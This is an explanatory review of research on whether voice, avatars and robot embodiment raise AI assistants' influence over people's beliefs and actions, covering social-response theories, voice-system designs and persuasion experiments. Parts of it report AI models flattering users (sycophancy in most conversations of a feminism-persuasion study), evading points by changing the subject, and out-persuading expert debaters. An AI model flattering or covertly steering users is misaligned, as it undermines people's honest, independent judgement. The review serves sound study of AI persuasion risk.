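# Voice, faces and robot bodies: do they increase AI's influence over people?

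## Influence, human-like cues and how AI systems speak

Most people first encountered large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, as text on a screen. Developers now also give them voices, animated faces and robot bodies. Researchers in psychology, human–computer interaction and AI safety want to know whether these additions change what people believe or do when the words stay the same.

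Influence here means any change a system causes in what a person believes, feels, reveals or does. It can be beneficial, as when a voice gets someone to take their tablets on time. A message's modality is the channel through which it arrives (text, speech, video, a robot in the room). Some channels carry social cues, which are features people associate with other people, such as a voice, a gaze or a name. Speech has prosody, which is its pitch, loudness, speed and rhythm, as distinct from the words. An avatar is an animated on-screen face or body through which a system speaks. Physical embodiment means having a body in the same room as the user.

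Two more terms describe users' psychological responses. Anthropomorphism is attributing human feelings, intentions or character to something that is not human. Social presence is the sense of being with another person or mind. Most explanations of why cues might add influence rely on one or both.

### What the studies measure

"Influence" covers a lot of ground, and studies that seem to disagree have often measured different things.

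| Outcome | Meaning | Usual measure |
|---|---|---|
| Liking | Finding the system pleasant, or preferring it to another | Ratings, side-by-side choices |
| Trust | Willingness to depend on the system | Questionnaire |
| Attitude change | A shift in belief or opinion | The same question before and after |
| Disclosure | Revealing personal information | Analysis of what people said |
| Reliance | Acting on the system's advice or output, whatever trust the person reports | How often people follow the advice |
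| Compliance | Doing what the system asks | Observed behaviour |

A couple might respond differently to the same navigation app. She finds its voice grating and would tell a researcher that she doesn't trust it, because it once sent her down a farm track. She still follows its directions, since she is late and has no map. He enjoys the voice and chats to it about his mother's illness, but he ignores the route because he knows the roads. When the app asks for permission to track their location all day, he agrees and she refuses. He shows more liking, trust, disclosure and compliance, while she shows more reliance. A study that used only a questionnaire would miss that the voice he likes has no effect on where he drives.

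Real data show similar splits. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) draws on a 28-day randomised trial of daily ChatGPT conversations. It reports that AI support was better only for people who had chosen it, but shifted preferences even among those who had not. In *AI Conversational Interviewing* (2026), an AI interviewed survey respondents by voice or text chat. People rated the two about equally, but spoken answers were much longer, and most of those who wanted a standard questionnaire next time had typed.

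### Holding the words still

That interview study also shows why a simple comparison of voice with text can mislead, since changing the channel usually changes several other things too. People talk faster than they type, so a spoken conversation of the same duration contains more words. *Voice-based debate with an AI adversary is associated with increased divergent ideation* (Jain and Wang, 2026) analysed 957 debates between university students and an AI opponent. The students who spoke were wordier and repeated themselves more than those who typed, but also covered more ideas. Jain and Wang suspect that the narrowing of people's thinking that earlier research attributed to AI was partly an effect of writing.

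The topic of conversation can also vary with the format. *Future You* (2025) describes a chatbot that plays an older version of the user through text, voice or an avatar. Psychological outcomes were equivalent across the three formats. But 52.6% of the text interactions dealt with careers, business and advice, while voice and avatar conversations covered a wider range of topics and were more often about family. Groups given the same chatbot with the same instructions therefore do not get the same content, because users supply part of it.

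In the interview study, respondents who chose to use voice came away with especially favourable views. The voice itself may have caused this, or people who like talking to machines may have been more likely to choose it. Separating these explanations would require randomly assigning people to a channel.

A fair test of whether voice itself affects people must keep the words the same. Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026) came close to this in *Same Words, Different Judgments*. They took 100 prompts from a public collection of chatbot conversations, each with two competing answers, and converted the answers to speech with a neutral synthetic voice. They randomly assigned people to read or hear the answers, and 94 participants rated them from 1 to 100. The estimated average difference between reading and listening was 1.71 points, too small to distinguish from zero. But readers and listeners preferred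 the same answer in only 53 of the 100 pairs, close to the roughly 50 expected by chance.

Part of that disagreement is noise. Where two answers scored nearly the same, a few ratings decided the winner, and agreement rose once the researchers counted only the clearer wins. But noise doesn't seem to explain all of it, because a statistical model that let the effect of listening vary from prompt to prompt fitted the data significantly better. Hearing an answer helped it in some cases and hurt it in others. These effects averaged out to zero, but the channel could still matter a good deal for particular messages.

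Even in this study, only the words were the same in both formats. Listeners had to play each clip to the end, while readers could skim, so a trial took 136 seconds with audio and 79 with text. Both groups rated longer answers higher, but the effect was stronger among readers. An experimenter could even out the time by releasing the text at speaking pace, but people don't normally read that way. The ratings also measured which answer people preferred, which is closer to liking than to belief or action.

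There is also a case for comparing voice and text without a fixed script. A fixed script isolates the effect of the voice, but in a real product the voice comes with longer turns, different topics and less skimming. If the combination changes what people do, a regulator or a parent may not care which part was responsible, though a designer deciding whether to make the voice less human does need to know. Both kinds of study are useful as long as readers don't use the result of one to answer the other's question.

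### What a small effect amounts to

Studies use different scales, so researchers convert their results to a common one. The usual effect size, Cohen's d, is the gap between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals vary around the average.

Suppose one group reads an argument for a new cycle lane and another hears the same argument. Afterwards the readers' support averages 50 on a scale of 0 to 100 and the listeners' averages 54, with a standard deviation of 20 in each group. Then

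d = (54 − 50) / 20 = 0.2,

which by convention counts as small. The two groups overlap almost completely. Pick one listener and one reader at random, and the listener will be the more supportive of the two about 56% of the time, where 50% would mean no effect at all.

Now suppose people sign a petition for the cycle lane only if their support passes 75. If the scores follow a bell curve, 10.6% of readers clear that bar and 14.7% of listeners do. Across a million people that is about 41,000 extra signatures, from a difference no individual would notice. (Attitudes rarely turn into action this neatly, so the figure is illustrative.)

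Small effects are also hard to detect. An experiment needs roughly 390 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect size (d) of 0.2, and more than 6,000 in each group for a d of 0.05. A study of 60 people that finds no effect is therefore weak evidence that the effect doesn't exist.

An AI system's total influence depends on how often people use it and how long the effects last, as well as on the effect size per conversation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) points out that pieces of digital content differ far more in how many people see them than in how persuasive they are per viewing, so exposure can matter more for mass persuasion. If a pleasant voice leads people to consult an assistant five times a day instead of once, the assistant's influence could grow even if the voice makes no single exchange more persuasive (d = 0). In the same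 research, persuasive effects shrank substantially within months for both AI and human persuaders, and an effect on donations was no longer detectable at follow-up. Multiplying a laboratory effect by the number of users therefore makes sense only for effects that last or that the system keeps renewing.

### Three ways to build a talking machine

How much a voice assistant can do with human-like cues depends on its design. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) describes the three designs that ChatGPT's voice feature has gone through. A user might say "I'm fine" in a shaky voice, pause for a second, then add, "It's just been a long week."

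The original ChatGPT Voice was a cascade, a chain of three models. The first transcribed the user's speech, the second, a language model, wrote a reply to the transcript, and the third read the reply aloud. If a user said "I'm fine" in a shaky voice, the language model received only the words. *C3* (2025), a benchmark for spoken dialogue, notes that cascades discard intonation during transcription, so they do badly when the meaning depends on how someone said something. *A Survey of Full-Duplex Spoken Dialogue Systems* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that older systems of this type treated about 300 milliseconds of silence as the end of a turn, so a pause of that length after "I'm fine" would have triggered a reply. Each model also adds its own delay, and *Discourse-Aware Dual-Track Streaming Response for Low-Latency Spoken Dialogue Systems* (2026) notes that the total is often far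 longer than the sub-second gaps of human conversation.

A turn-based speech model, such as the one behind ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode, takes in and produces audio within a single model, so a shake in the user's voice now reaches the part of the system that composes the reply. eWeek's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Live* describes a Google speech model that detects frustration or confusion from a user's tone and speed. But pauses are still a problem, because the speech model cannot start until a separate, much smaller model, the turn detector, signals that the user has finished. *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI* (Uberti and Malkani, 2026) describes the difficulty this caused at OpenAI, where a detector that triggered too early cut the user off and one that triggered too late made the reply feel sluggish.

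A full-duplex model processes incoming audio while it produces its own, so it and the user can talk at once, as people can on a telephone call. OpenAI released one, GPT-Live, on 8 July 2026. Many times a second, the model chooses whether to speak, keep listening, pause, interrupt or call on another tool. After the shaky "I'm fine", it could stay silent or murmur "mhmm" while the user carries on. It keeps both the tone and the timing, and it can also make the small noises people use to show they are paying attention, a cue that the older designs could hardly produce.

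Some of the user's tone may still be lost inside the system. GPT-Live passes harder questions to a separate reasoning model and keeps talking while it waits. OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026) introduced a version for outside developers in September. In that version the second model works in text, so the shake in the voice presumably reaches it only if the voice model describes it in words. Parts of OpenAI's safety infrastructure also still depend on separate written messages, and Uberti and Malkani explain that a server has to reconstruct these from the overlapping speech. The safety checks run during the conversation, according to OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026).

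These generations describe OpenAI's products better than the whole field. *DuplexCascade* (2026) reports that most deployed systems are still cascades, and it builds a full-duplex assistant from a cascade by splitting the conversation into very short turns. Google's Duplex, a modular system, was already booking restaurant tables by phone in 2018. Lu and colleagues found that developers had applied the label "full-duplex" to more than a dozen recent systems with substantially different abilities. They also found that many of these systems handle fewer kinds of interaction in practice than their design would allow, so a product's label is a poor guide to which cues its users hear.

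The newest design is also the hardest to study in experiments. A cascade writes its reply before speaking it, so a researcher can show the text to one group and play the audio to another. But when the newest design murmurs "mhmm" in the middle of the user's sentence, there is no written equivalent to compare it with. The developer version further complicates experiments because businesses can set the assistant's tone, pace and conversational style through written instructions, so the same model can sound quite different in two companies' products.

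*One Model Talks, Another One Thinks* reports OpenAI's finding that human raters preferred the new design, GPT-Live-1, to Advanced Voice Mode 75.7% of the time in matched conversations of five to ten minutes. The raters judged flow, interruptions and naturalness, but nobody tested whether they believed the new model more readily or did more of what it suggested.

### How many people talk to these systems

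OpenAI reported in July 2026 that more than 150 million people a week talk to ChatGPT through features such as Voice and Dictation. Dictation only turns the user's speech into text, and the answer can come back in writing, so fewer people heard ChatGPT speak. OpenAI did not say how many.

ChatGPT is one of several AI assistants that can speak. Google released Gemini 4 Live, which starts to speak after a delay of 0.39 seconds, on 2 December 2026 (McNeal, 2026, *Google rolls out Gemini 4 Live*). Amazon includes its Alexa+ assistant free with Prime membership (Hively, 2026, *Amazon Prime comes with an Alexa upgrade you should know about*). Anthropic made its larger models available in Claude's voice mode in July (Gangwar, 2026, *Claude's voice mode is getting a lot more useful*).

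OpenAI expects voice to become the main way people use AI, according to Axios' *OpenAI bets voice will become AI's primary interface with new models* (2026). It reportedly plans a portable smart speaker without a screen, with devices on sale in early 2027. Someone using ChatGPT on a phone can stop listening and read the answer, but they couldn't do that on a speaker without a screen.

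## Theories of why a voice or a body might add influence

In the 1990s, researchers at Stanford University began repeating classic experiments on how people treat each other, with a computer in place of one of the people. For example, earlier studies had established that people like those who praise them, so the researchers ran the experiment again with a machine giving the praise. After 35 studies of computers, television and other media, Reeves and Nass (1996) concluded in *The Media Equation* that people respond to media much as they respond to real people and places.

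The theory psychologists call "computers are social actors" starts from evolution. For nearly all of human history, anything that behaved socially was a person, so people never needed a way to tell a person from a convincing imitation. Reeves and Nass describe the resulting automatic rule as "When in doubt, treat it as human." People can override this rule, but doing so takes effort, and they tend to lapse when tired or busy. Reeves and Nass tell of a US congressional hearing where the entertainer Shari Lewis had her hand puppet, Lamb Chop, comment on television violence. A senator asked Lewis whether she agreed with Lamb Chop, and none of the senators laughed right away.

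Reeves and Nass's theory doesn't require users to believe that a machine has feelings, and the two researchers considered that belief rare. Nass and Youngme Moon later called users' social responses to machines "mindless". In their account, a few cues set off a social script (a learned routine for dealing with people), and the user follows it while ignoring the signs that no person is there.

If this is right, a machine can influence people in the ordinary ways they influence each other. People return favours, side with teammates and spare each other's feelings. *Building a Stronger CASA* (Gambino, Fox and Ratan, 2020) lists early experiments in which participants rated a computer more favourably if it was on their team, and preferred computers that flattered them.

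### The politeness experiment

Voters usually give kinder answers to a mayor who asks "How am I doing?" than to a pollster who asks about the mayor. In one of the founding studies, Reeves and Nass tested whether people would be as polite to a computer that asked about itself.

Each participant sat at a computer that displayed only text and buttons. It presented 20 facts about American life, such as the share of teenagers who kiss on the first date, and asked how much the participant already knew about each. Everyone saw the same facts in the same order, though participants thought their answers affected what came next. The computer then tested the participants, marked the test and displayed praise for its own performance. Half the participants rated the session on the same computer, while the other half answered identical questions on a second computer across the room.

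Those who stayed at the first computer gave it higher ratings on 20 of 22 adjectives, such as "competent" and "friendly". Their answers also varied less, as would be expected if politeness led them to give similar scores. Afterwards, all the participants said they would never change a rating to be polite to a computer. Reeves and Nass took this as a sign that the response was unconscious. They also considered whether people were being polite to the programmer, but participants who used both computers assumed the same person had programmed them, so they had just as much reason to be polite at the second.

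The same gap appeared when the comparison group answered with pencil and paper, and again when the computers spoke. But the voices made people no more polite than text had. Reeves and Nass wrote that voices were "apparently no big deal", because people need so little encouragement to respond socially.

So the original theory gives little reason to expect a talking assistant to have more influence than a typing one, because if plain text already triggers the full social response, adding a voice would not strengthen it.

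The experiments were too small to rule out an effect of voice. *Are People Polite to Computers?* (Nass, Moon and Carney, 1999) reports 30 participants in the text study and 30 in the voice study, each split into three groups of ten. With groups that small, a difference is statistically significant only if it exceeds about 0.94 standard deviations, so a voice could have made people considerably more polite without the studies detecting it. Small samples also exaggerate the effects they detect, because only very large estimates reach significance.

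### Attempts to repeat the result

In *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, Heyselaar (2023) repeated the text experiment with 132 participants in the Netherlands, following the original scripts. In the 1990s, ratings averaged 5.6 when given on the same computer and 4.5 when given on the other one. In Heyselaar's study, both averages were 5.7 (d = −0.03), and answers were no more uniform on the same computer than on the other one.

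With that many people, the 95% confidence interval for the effect runs from roughly −0.37 to 0.31. The original gap of about 1.6 standard deviations is far outside that range, but a small effect, such as 0.2, is still possible.

Heyselaar also suggests that participants may have assumed the two computers were connected through the cloud, and so were polite to both. Both averages are close to the original "polite" score, which is compatible with this explanation. A group answering on paper would have helped test it, but Heyselaar left that group out because paper differs from a screen in other ways.

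Studies with more human-like machines have not clearly reproduced the effect. In *Media Equation Revisited*, Hoffmann, Krämer and colleagues (2009) had 63 people talk for ten minutes with Max, an animated character. People rated Max better when Max asked the questions than when they filled in a paper form in the same room, but the difference was significant on only one of four scales, competence. People who filled in the form in another room, where they should have felt freest to be rude, did not rate Max significantly lower than those whom Max questioned. An online atlas of replications lists one attempt to repeat the work of Nass and colleagues, a 2020 robot study by Leichtmann and Nitsch, and classes it as failed.

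*Evolving chatbots, shifted perceptions* (2026) reports a near-replication of an experiment on chatbots that write in a conversational, human style. The style still increased social presence and, through it, improved people's attitude to the brand. But the effects were generally smaller than in the original, and the style had no significant overall effect on warmth.

Other researchers have tested the stronger claim that people treat machines and humans alike. Shechtman and Horowitz (2003), in *Media Inequality in Conversation*, gave all participants the same scripted text partner but told some that it was a person in the next room. Those participants did much more to build a relationship with it. Aharoni and Fridlund (2006) found that people tried harder to please an interviewer they believed was human. These results count against a full "media equation", but they don't show whether adding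 a voice to a machine makes people respond to it more.

### Novelty or stronger cues?

Heyselaar argues that the replication failed because desktop computers were no longer novel by 2022. In the early 1990s, few people had used a computer that behaved socially, so one that praised itself was surprising. Heyselaar cites experiments that found social responses to technologies that were new at the time, including a talking navigation system in 2005 and the Alexa voice assistant, and others that found none once a technology had become familiar.

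The novelty explanation is hard to test because it is unclear which technologies count as new. Heyselaar classes a text chatbot in 2003 as no longer novel, although many people at the time had never used one. Unless researchers measure novelty separately, they can label a technology new or old to fit their results. Following the same users over time is a better test. Heyselaar cites a study in which people talked to a chatbot "friend" for three weeks and rated it lower on intimacy and likability with each conversation. If novelty explains the influence of today's expressive voices, that influence should also fade with repeated use.

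Gambino and colleagues offer the related explanation that people have learned new scripts for dealing with machines. Someone who has used a voice assistant for years may give it curt orders without thinking, just as they greet a neighbour without thinking. This accounts for the failed replications, but it doesn't predict whether the assistant will gain or lose influence, because users could get into the habit of ignoring its suggestions or of following them without checking.

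Lombard and Xu (2021), in *Social Responses to Media Technologies in the 21st Century*, propose that the strength of social cues matters more than their number. They call a face, eye gaze, gestures, a human-sounding voice and a humanlike or animal-like shape "primary" cues, any one of which is enough to make a machine seem like a social being. Wording, size, most movement and a machine-sounding voice are "secondary" cues, which are less reliable. On this view, adding cues should strengthen the response, but replacing a robotic voice with a natural one should make more difference than adding several weak cues to a text chatbot.

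Cue strength can't explain why Heyselaar's result differed from the original, because both experiments used the same plain text. The theory could still be right about modern assistants, which have far stronger cues than the programs in either experiment. But it is hard to refute, because Lombard and Xu hold that every media technology has some potential to evoke a social response, and that personality and context also affect the response. They even find a subtle social element in using a hammer. A defender of the theory can therefore always attribute a null result to the wrong users or the wrong setting. The theory's ranking of cues is more useful, because an experiment could contradict it.

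A voice may also affect whom users think they are responding to. Gambino and colleagues count a machine as a social actor only if people see it as the source of a message, and not just a channel for someone else's. Lombard and Xu describe an early experiment in which changing the voice affected people's judgements more than changing the computer it came from. A company could therefore present one assistant as several advisers just by giving it several voices. In *CASA renovations*, Ratan, Jang and colleagues (2025) studied a humanlike representative that is separate from the technology it speaks for. They suggest that anthropomorphism may help explain how the representative affects attitudes to that technology.

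### Presence, loneliness and mental shortcuts

Short, Williams and Christie developed social presence theory in the 1970s, before the Stanford experiments, to compare ways of communicating, such as letters, telephone calls and meetings. They treated presence as a quality of the medium. The more of a person's voice, expression and posture a medium carries, the more that person seems to be there. Later researchers applied the idea to machines, where the presence is that of the machine itself rather than of a person at the other end.

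The theory predicts that influence increases from text to voice, then to an avatar, then to a robot in the room. It is harder to refuse a request when someone seems to be present. But that sense of presence should also make people more guarded about anything embarrassing. Reeves and Nass themselves acknowledged good evidence that people answer sensitive questions more truthfully to a computer than to another person. People might therefore comply more with a human-like interviewer but disclose less to it.

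The three-factor theory of anthropomorphism, which Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo published in 2007, describes what makes people more likely to attribute human qualities to nonhuman things. The first factor is how readily their knowledge about humans comes to mind, which a voice or a face should increase. The second is the need to understand and predict what something will do, so people should be more likely to say a car is "being difficult" if it starts only on some mornings. The third is the need for company, so lonely people should anthropomorphise more.

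This theory predicts that the same voice will affect people differently. A widower who lives alone may come to regard a talking speaker as company, while his daughter, who visits with her three children, uses it as a kitchen timer. The average of their responses would describe neither person. The second factor also suggests that effects may fade, because a system becomes less puzzling as its user gets to know it.

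However, anthropomorphism does not necessarily increase influence. Someone who attributes intentions to an assistant may decide that it means well, or that it is trying to sell them something. Lombard and Xu cite an experiment in which cartoon characters made a computer seem more attractive and trustworthy but did not make its flattery more effective.

Dual-process theories of persuasion, such as Petty and Cacioppo's elaboration likelihood model, distinguish between judging a message by weighing its arguments carefully and judging it by shortcuts, such as whether the speaker sounds confident or likeable. People weigh the arguments when they have the motivation and the opportunity, and otherwise rely on shortcuts. A pleasant voice should therefore matter more when people choose toothpaste than when they choose a cancer treatment.

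Sundar's MAIN model, published in 2008, proposes that four features of a technology can trigger mental shortcuts about whether to believe it. The features are modality, agency, interactivity and navigability, which give the model its name. Some of these shortcuts conflict. Hearing or seeing something can make it seem more real than reading it would. But people may also assume that machines are objective, and an assistant that sounds like a chatty friend could lose that advantage. Under the model, a voice can therefore raise or lower credibility, depending on which shortcut has the stronger effect.

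### Reasons to expect no gain, or a loss

Listening takes longer than reading, and listeners can't skim. They also can't easily slow down for a difficult part or go back to check a figure, as readers can.

Dual-process theories imply that voice would make good arguments less persuasive and bad ones more persuasive. Suppose an assistant recommends a pension fund because its fees are lower, and supports this with a calculation. A reader can follow the calculation and be convinced, while a listener may lose track. If the assistant instead says that everybody is switching to the fund, a reader has time to notice that this is a weak reason, while a listener may accept it. The two effects could cancel out in an average, so experimenters should vary the quality of the argument as well as whether it is spoken or written.

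A human-like voice also raises expectations. An assistant that sounds like an attentive friend but forgets what the user said a minute ago may disappoint more than a text-only assistant making the same mistake. Lombard and Xu argue that every such failure reminds people with unrealistically high expectations that they are dealing with a machine, which weakens their social response. That response should weaken most where the voice has improved faster than the system behind it.

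The best-known theory of why a voice or a body might reduce influence is the uncanny valley, which the Japanese roboticist Masahiro Mori proposed in 1970. Mori suggested that people warm to a robot as it becomes more human-like, but suddenly find it eerie when it looks almost human. They warm to it again only as the resemblance becomes complete. Mori thought that movement would make the effect stronger. The theory was about appearance, so applying it to an almost-human voice is an extrapolation. A mismatch between face and voice might still cause problems. Gambino and colleagues describe an experiment in which people took longer to judge a character when its face and voice were not equally human.

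Lombard and Xu count eeriness as a sign of strong social presence, because people would not react so strongly to a mere object. If they are right, stronger presence can come with less influence, since an eerie face is hard to ignore but probably a poor way to persuade someone.

### What each theory predicts

The table shows how much influence each theory implies when the words stay the same. Most of the theories were written to explain social responses or credibility, and none dealt with today's assistants, so many entries are inferences.

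| Theory | Text | Voice | Avatar | Robot | Further prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computers are social actors (original) | Full social response | Same as text | Same as text | Same as text | Experience makes no difference |
| Cue strength (Lombard and Xu) | Low | Higher if it sounds human | Higher | Higher if humanlike | One strong cue beats several weak ones |
| Novelty (Heyselaar) | Little, now familiar | Early gain | Early gain | Early gain | Gains fade with use |
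| Learned scripts (Gambino and colleagues) | Depends on habit | Depends on habit | Depends on habit | Depends on habit | Experienced users differ from new ones |
| Social presence | Lowest | Higher | Higher still | Highest | Less disclosure of embarrassing facts |
| Three-factor theory | Low | Higher | Higher | Higher | Larger gains among lonely users |
| Mental shortcuts (MAIN, dual-process) | Favours strong arguments | Favours weak arguments | Favours weak arguments | Favours weak arguments | Smaller effects when the stakes are high |
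| Slow speech | Baseline | Lower for complex content | Lower for complex content | Lower for complex content | No loss for short, simple messages |
| Uncanny valley | No effect | Uncertain | Lower if almost human | Lower still if almost human | Influence recovers with a perfect likeness |

Social presence, cue strength and the three-factor theory would explain a steady rise in influence from text to robot about equally well, so the last column is more useful for telling them apart. If lonely people gain no more than others from a voice, that counts against the three-factor theory but not against cue strength. If a voice's advantage is as large in the sixth week as in the first, novelty is a poor explanation.

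## Experiments comparing speech with text

No published trial appears to have tested these theories directly by randomly assigning people to type or talk to the same language model and measuring how much it changed their minds. In *The AI's Poker Face*, Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026) call the evidence comparing voice agents with text agents sparse. They cite a study by Voorveld and colleagues (2025), in which people thought better of a brand when a voice agent's intonation matched the structure of what it was saying. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) reports a four-week trial that randomly assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT by text or in one of two voices, but it concerns their emotional state rather than persuasion.

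The rest of the evidence is indirect. Psychologists have compared written and spoken versions of the same human messages. A few teams have let people speak with a language model, but without a matching typed version. Experiments with typed conversations show what makes a language model persuasive, which gives some idea of what it might lose by speaking.

### Human messages, read and heard

In 1976 the psychologists Shelly Chaiken and Alice Eagly gave students an easy or difficult version of a persuasive message as a text, an audiotape or a videotape. The easy version persuaded people most on video, less on audio and least in writing. The difficult version persuaded people most in writing. Readers also understood the difficult version better than listeners and viewers did, whereas all three groups understood the easy version equally well.

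This fits the prediction that speech loses influence when the content is complex. But developers can make the content easier to follow by having a language model present the same case in shorter sentences.

Chaiken and Eagly published further experiments in 1983, in which the speaker came across as either likeable or unlikeable. The speaker's likeability mattered much more to people who heard or saw the speaker than to people who read the message. A voice seems to draw attention to the speaker, so it helps a speaker people like and can harm one they don't. A company that gives its assistant a voice takes the same risk, although it can test many voices before choosing one.

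In experiments published in 2015, Juliana Schroeder and Nicholas Epley tested whether a voice makes the speaker seem more intelligent. Business students recorded short pitches to employers they wanted to work for. Evaluators then watched a pitch, listened to it or read a transcript. Evaluators who heard the student speak rated the student as more thoughtful and intelligent, and were keener to hire them, than those who read the same words. Adding video to the audio made little difference. Professional recruiters reacted the same way.

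The two researchers applied the idea to machines a year later. People who heard a human voice read a computer-generated script were more likely to think a person had written it than people who read the script themselves. A voice without natural changes in pace and intonation did not have this effect. Older assistants had roughly this kind of flat voice, while today's sound expressive. However, someone who opens ChatGPT already knows that a machine is replying. Another limitation is that these experiments measured what people thought of a speaker or author, and someone can find a speaker thoughtful without accepting the argument.

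In *The (Minimal) Persuasive Advantage of Political Video over Text* (2021), Chloe Wittenberg and colleagues tested 72 political clips in two experiments with 7,609 Americans in total. For each message, a participant watched the video, read a detailed transcript of it or, as a control, received neither. Viewers were more likely than readers to believe that the events in the clip had really happened. The two groups differed much less in their attitudes and intended actions, and this held across different clips and kinds of people.

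Whether that advantage is "minimal" depends on the comparison. The gap between video and text was about as large as the gap between text and no message, or smaller. So if a transcript moved attitudes by 2 points on a 100-point scale, the video might have moved them by up to 4. A campaign might pay well to double its effect. Some of the video's extra effect probably came from the pictures, which a voice alone doesn't have. When Broukhim and colleagues had people read or hear the same chatbot answers, the average ratings were almost identical.

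All these experiments used fixed messages, which work differently from conversation. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), GPT-4o shifted opinions 41% more (2.94 percentage points) in a typed conversation than with a single written message, and GPT-4.5 shifted them 52% more. A voice could affect a conversation in ways it can't affect a recording, for example by changing how long people keep talking or how much they argue back.

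### Conversations with a speaking model

Frantzi and colleagues ran the most thorough study of spoken persuasion by a language model. They asked 616 adults in the UK to place their view of feminism on a scale from 0 ("not gone far enough") to 10 ("gone too far"). A control group then recorded a short statement of their views, while everyone else talked with GPT-4o, a since-retired OpenAI model, for up to 12 minutes. Afterward, all participants answered the question again.

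For one group, the researchers told the model to hold that feminism had not gone far enough. For a second, they told it to hold that feminism had gone too far, and for a third they assigned it no position. They also told it to maintain its position "if tenable", keep its replies short and keep the conversation going. They did not tell it to persuade anyone.

| Position given to the model | People | Shift compared with control | 95% confidence interval | Shift in standard deviations |
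|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not far enough | 151 | −0.96 | −1.27 to −0.65 | −0.36 |
| None | 164 | −0.37 | −0.64 to −0.10 | −0.14 |
| Too far | 137 | +0.38 | +0.14 to +0.62 | +0.14 |

A negative number means a shift towards "not far enough". The last two columns are calculated from the published standard errors and the spread of opinions before the conversation (2.68 points). Opinions in the control group hardly changed.

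The two groups whose models took opposite sides ended up 1.34 points apart, or half a standard deviation. People in both groups had talked about feminism for about ten minutes, so the gap must come from what the model said. The smaller shift in the group whose model had no assigned position is harder to interpret. Frantzi and colleagues think GPT-4o leaned towards "not far enough" by default. But the control group spent less time on the subject, so some people in the other group may have changed their answer just because they had thought about it for longer.

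The model also argued better for one side than for the other. It brought in new evidence in 98% of the conversations where it argued that feminism had not gone far enough, and in 88% of those where it took the opposite view. In the latter conversations it also hedged more, changed the subject to avoid a point 55% of the time, and addressed people's reasons for disagreeing only about a quarter of the time. The researchers suspect that training made the first position easier for the model to defend, though they accept that there may be fewer widely accepted arguments for the second. Both versions spoke in the same cheerful voice, but the one with the better arguments had the larger effect.

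Another possible explanation for a chatbot's influence is sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear. Frantzi and colleagues used a second language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to detect it in the transcripts, after checking its classifications against those of human coders. The model classified 87% to 98% of conversations as sycophantic, depending on the group. These conversations changed opinions no more than the others did (a difference of −0.05 points).

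Comparing sycophantic conversations with the rest is a weak test, because only about 40 of the 452 conversations were free of sycophancy. The confidence interval runs from roughly −0.54 to +0.44, wide enough to include an effect as large as that of arguing that feminism had gone too far. The researchers also didn't control how sycophantic the model was, so the people it flattered may have differed from the others.

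Sycophancy had a much clearer link with how people felt afterwards. On scales of 0 to 10, people rated sycophantic conversations 1.7 points more persuasive and reported feeling 1.9 points more positive. Yet they found the three versions of the model about equally persuasive, even though one had changed opinions more than twice as much as the others, so a developer who relied on user ratings would not have noticed the difference.

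The study has the usual limits of testing one model on one topic and taking only one measurement, right after the conversation. About 29% of the people who passed the first attention check dropped out or were excluded, many because of technical problems.

The system also had a narrower range of vocal cues than the newest assistants. Frantzi and colleagues describe it as full-duplex because people could interrupt it, but it was a cascade, which converts speech to text before the language model processes it. GPT-4o therefore received no information about whether someone's voice sounded hesitant or annoyed. The study shows that a model can shift opinions by speaking, but it had no text group, so it can't show whether the voice increased the effect, reduced it or made no difference.

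*A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) included both typed and spoken conversations. GPT-5 argued against whichever side the participant leaned towards. Participants rated their agreement with a claim, such as "Social media are making people stupid", before the conversation, after each of the AI's messages and at the end. One group of 32 people typed about standard topics, a second group of 106 typed about a decision in their own lives, and a third group of 24 spoke. All three groups moved further towards the AI's side than a control group that discussed something unrelated.

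The result was p = 0.002 for the speakers and p < 0.001 for each of the typing groups. A p-value depends on the number of people as well as the size of the effect, so the lower values for typing don't show that it worked better. Moore and colleagues compared each group with the control group, but did not compare speakers with typists. With 24 people in one group and 32 in the other, that comparison would have had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it was about 0.76 standard deviations or more, which is twice the largest shift in the feminism study. The control group seems to have been even smaller, since the four groups add up to 171 people, which leaves nine for the control group.

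The speakers could read a transcript on the screen while they talked, so their group tested speech combined with text. Each clip lasted at most 30 seconds. Someone who lost track of a spoken argument could look back at the transcript, which removes one of the main disadvantages of listening.

Moore and colleagues asked people for their views after every message, a method that is more useful than the comparison itself. They found that about half the people they analysed barely changed their views, while the rest changed theirs a lot early on and then drifted partly back. The same method could show, in a trial of voice against text, whether people's views shift at the moment the voice turns warm or urgent.

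OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) describes an experiment with more than 3,800 people in US states where the Senate race was not close. They listened to a political audio clip from the AI or a human, or had a conversation with one of them, and OpenAI measured changes in their hypothetical party preference. The AI's clips had 78% of the effect of the human clips, and its conversations had 65% of the effect of human conversations. A week later, the effects were close to zero, at 0.8% for the AI conversations and −0.72% for the AI clips.

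OpenAI rated GPT-4o's persuasion risk as "low" for voice and just inside "medium" for text, but the two ratings aren't directly comparable because they came from different tests. The text test measured opinions on political topics and compared the AI with articles by professional writers; the AI was more persuasive in three of twelve cases. The voice test measured party preference and compared the AI with other speakers. People change their party less readily than their view on a single issue, so the voice test may have been harder.

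Before the release, outside testers told OpenAI they feared that false information would be more persuasive in an emotional voice. The experiment didn't address this, and its comparison with humans is out of date because language models have since become much more persuasive.

### How much a voice can say in ten minutes

The evidence for that improvement comes from typed conversations. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues had people chat with either an AI or a human about one of ten UK policy issues. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues and had paid time to research them. The AI still shifted opinions by 4.6 percentage points more than the debaters did, and by 5.9 points more than professional fundraisers did. The median fundraiser had held about 10,000 conversations in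 their career, but the fundraisers had to type for this study.

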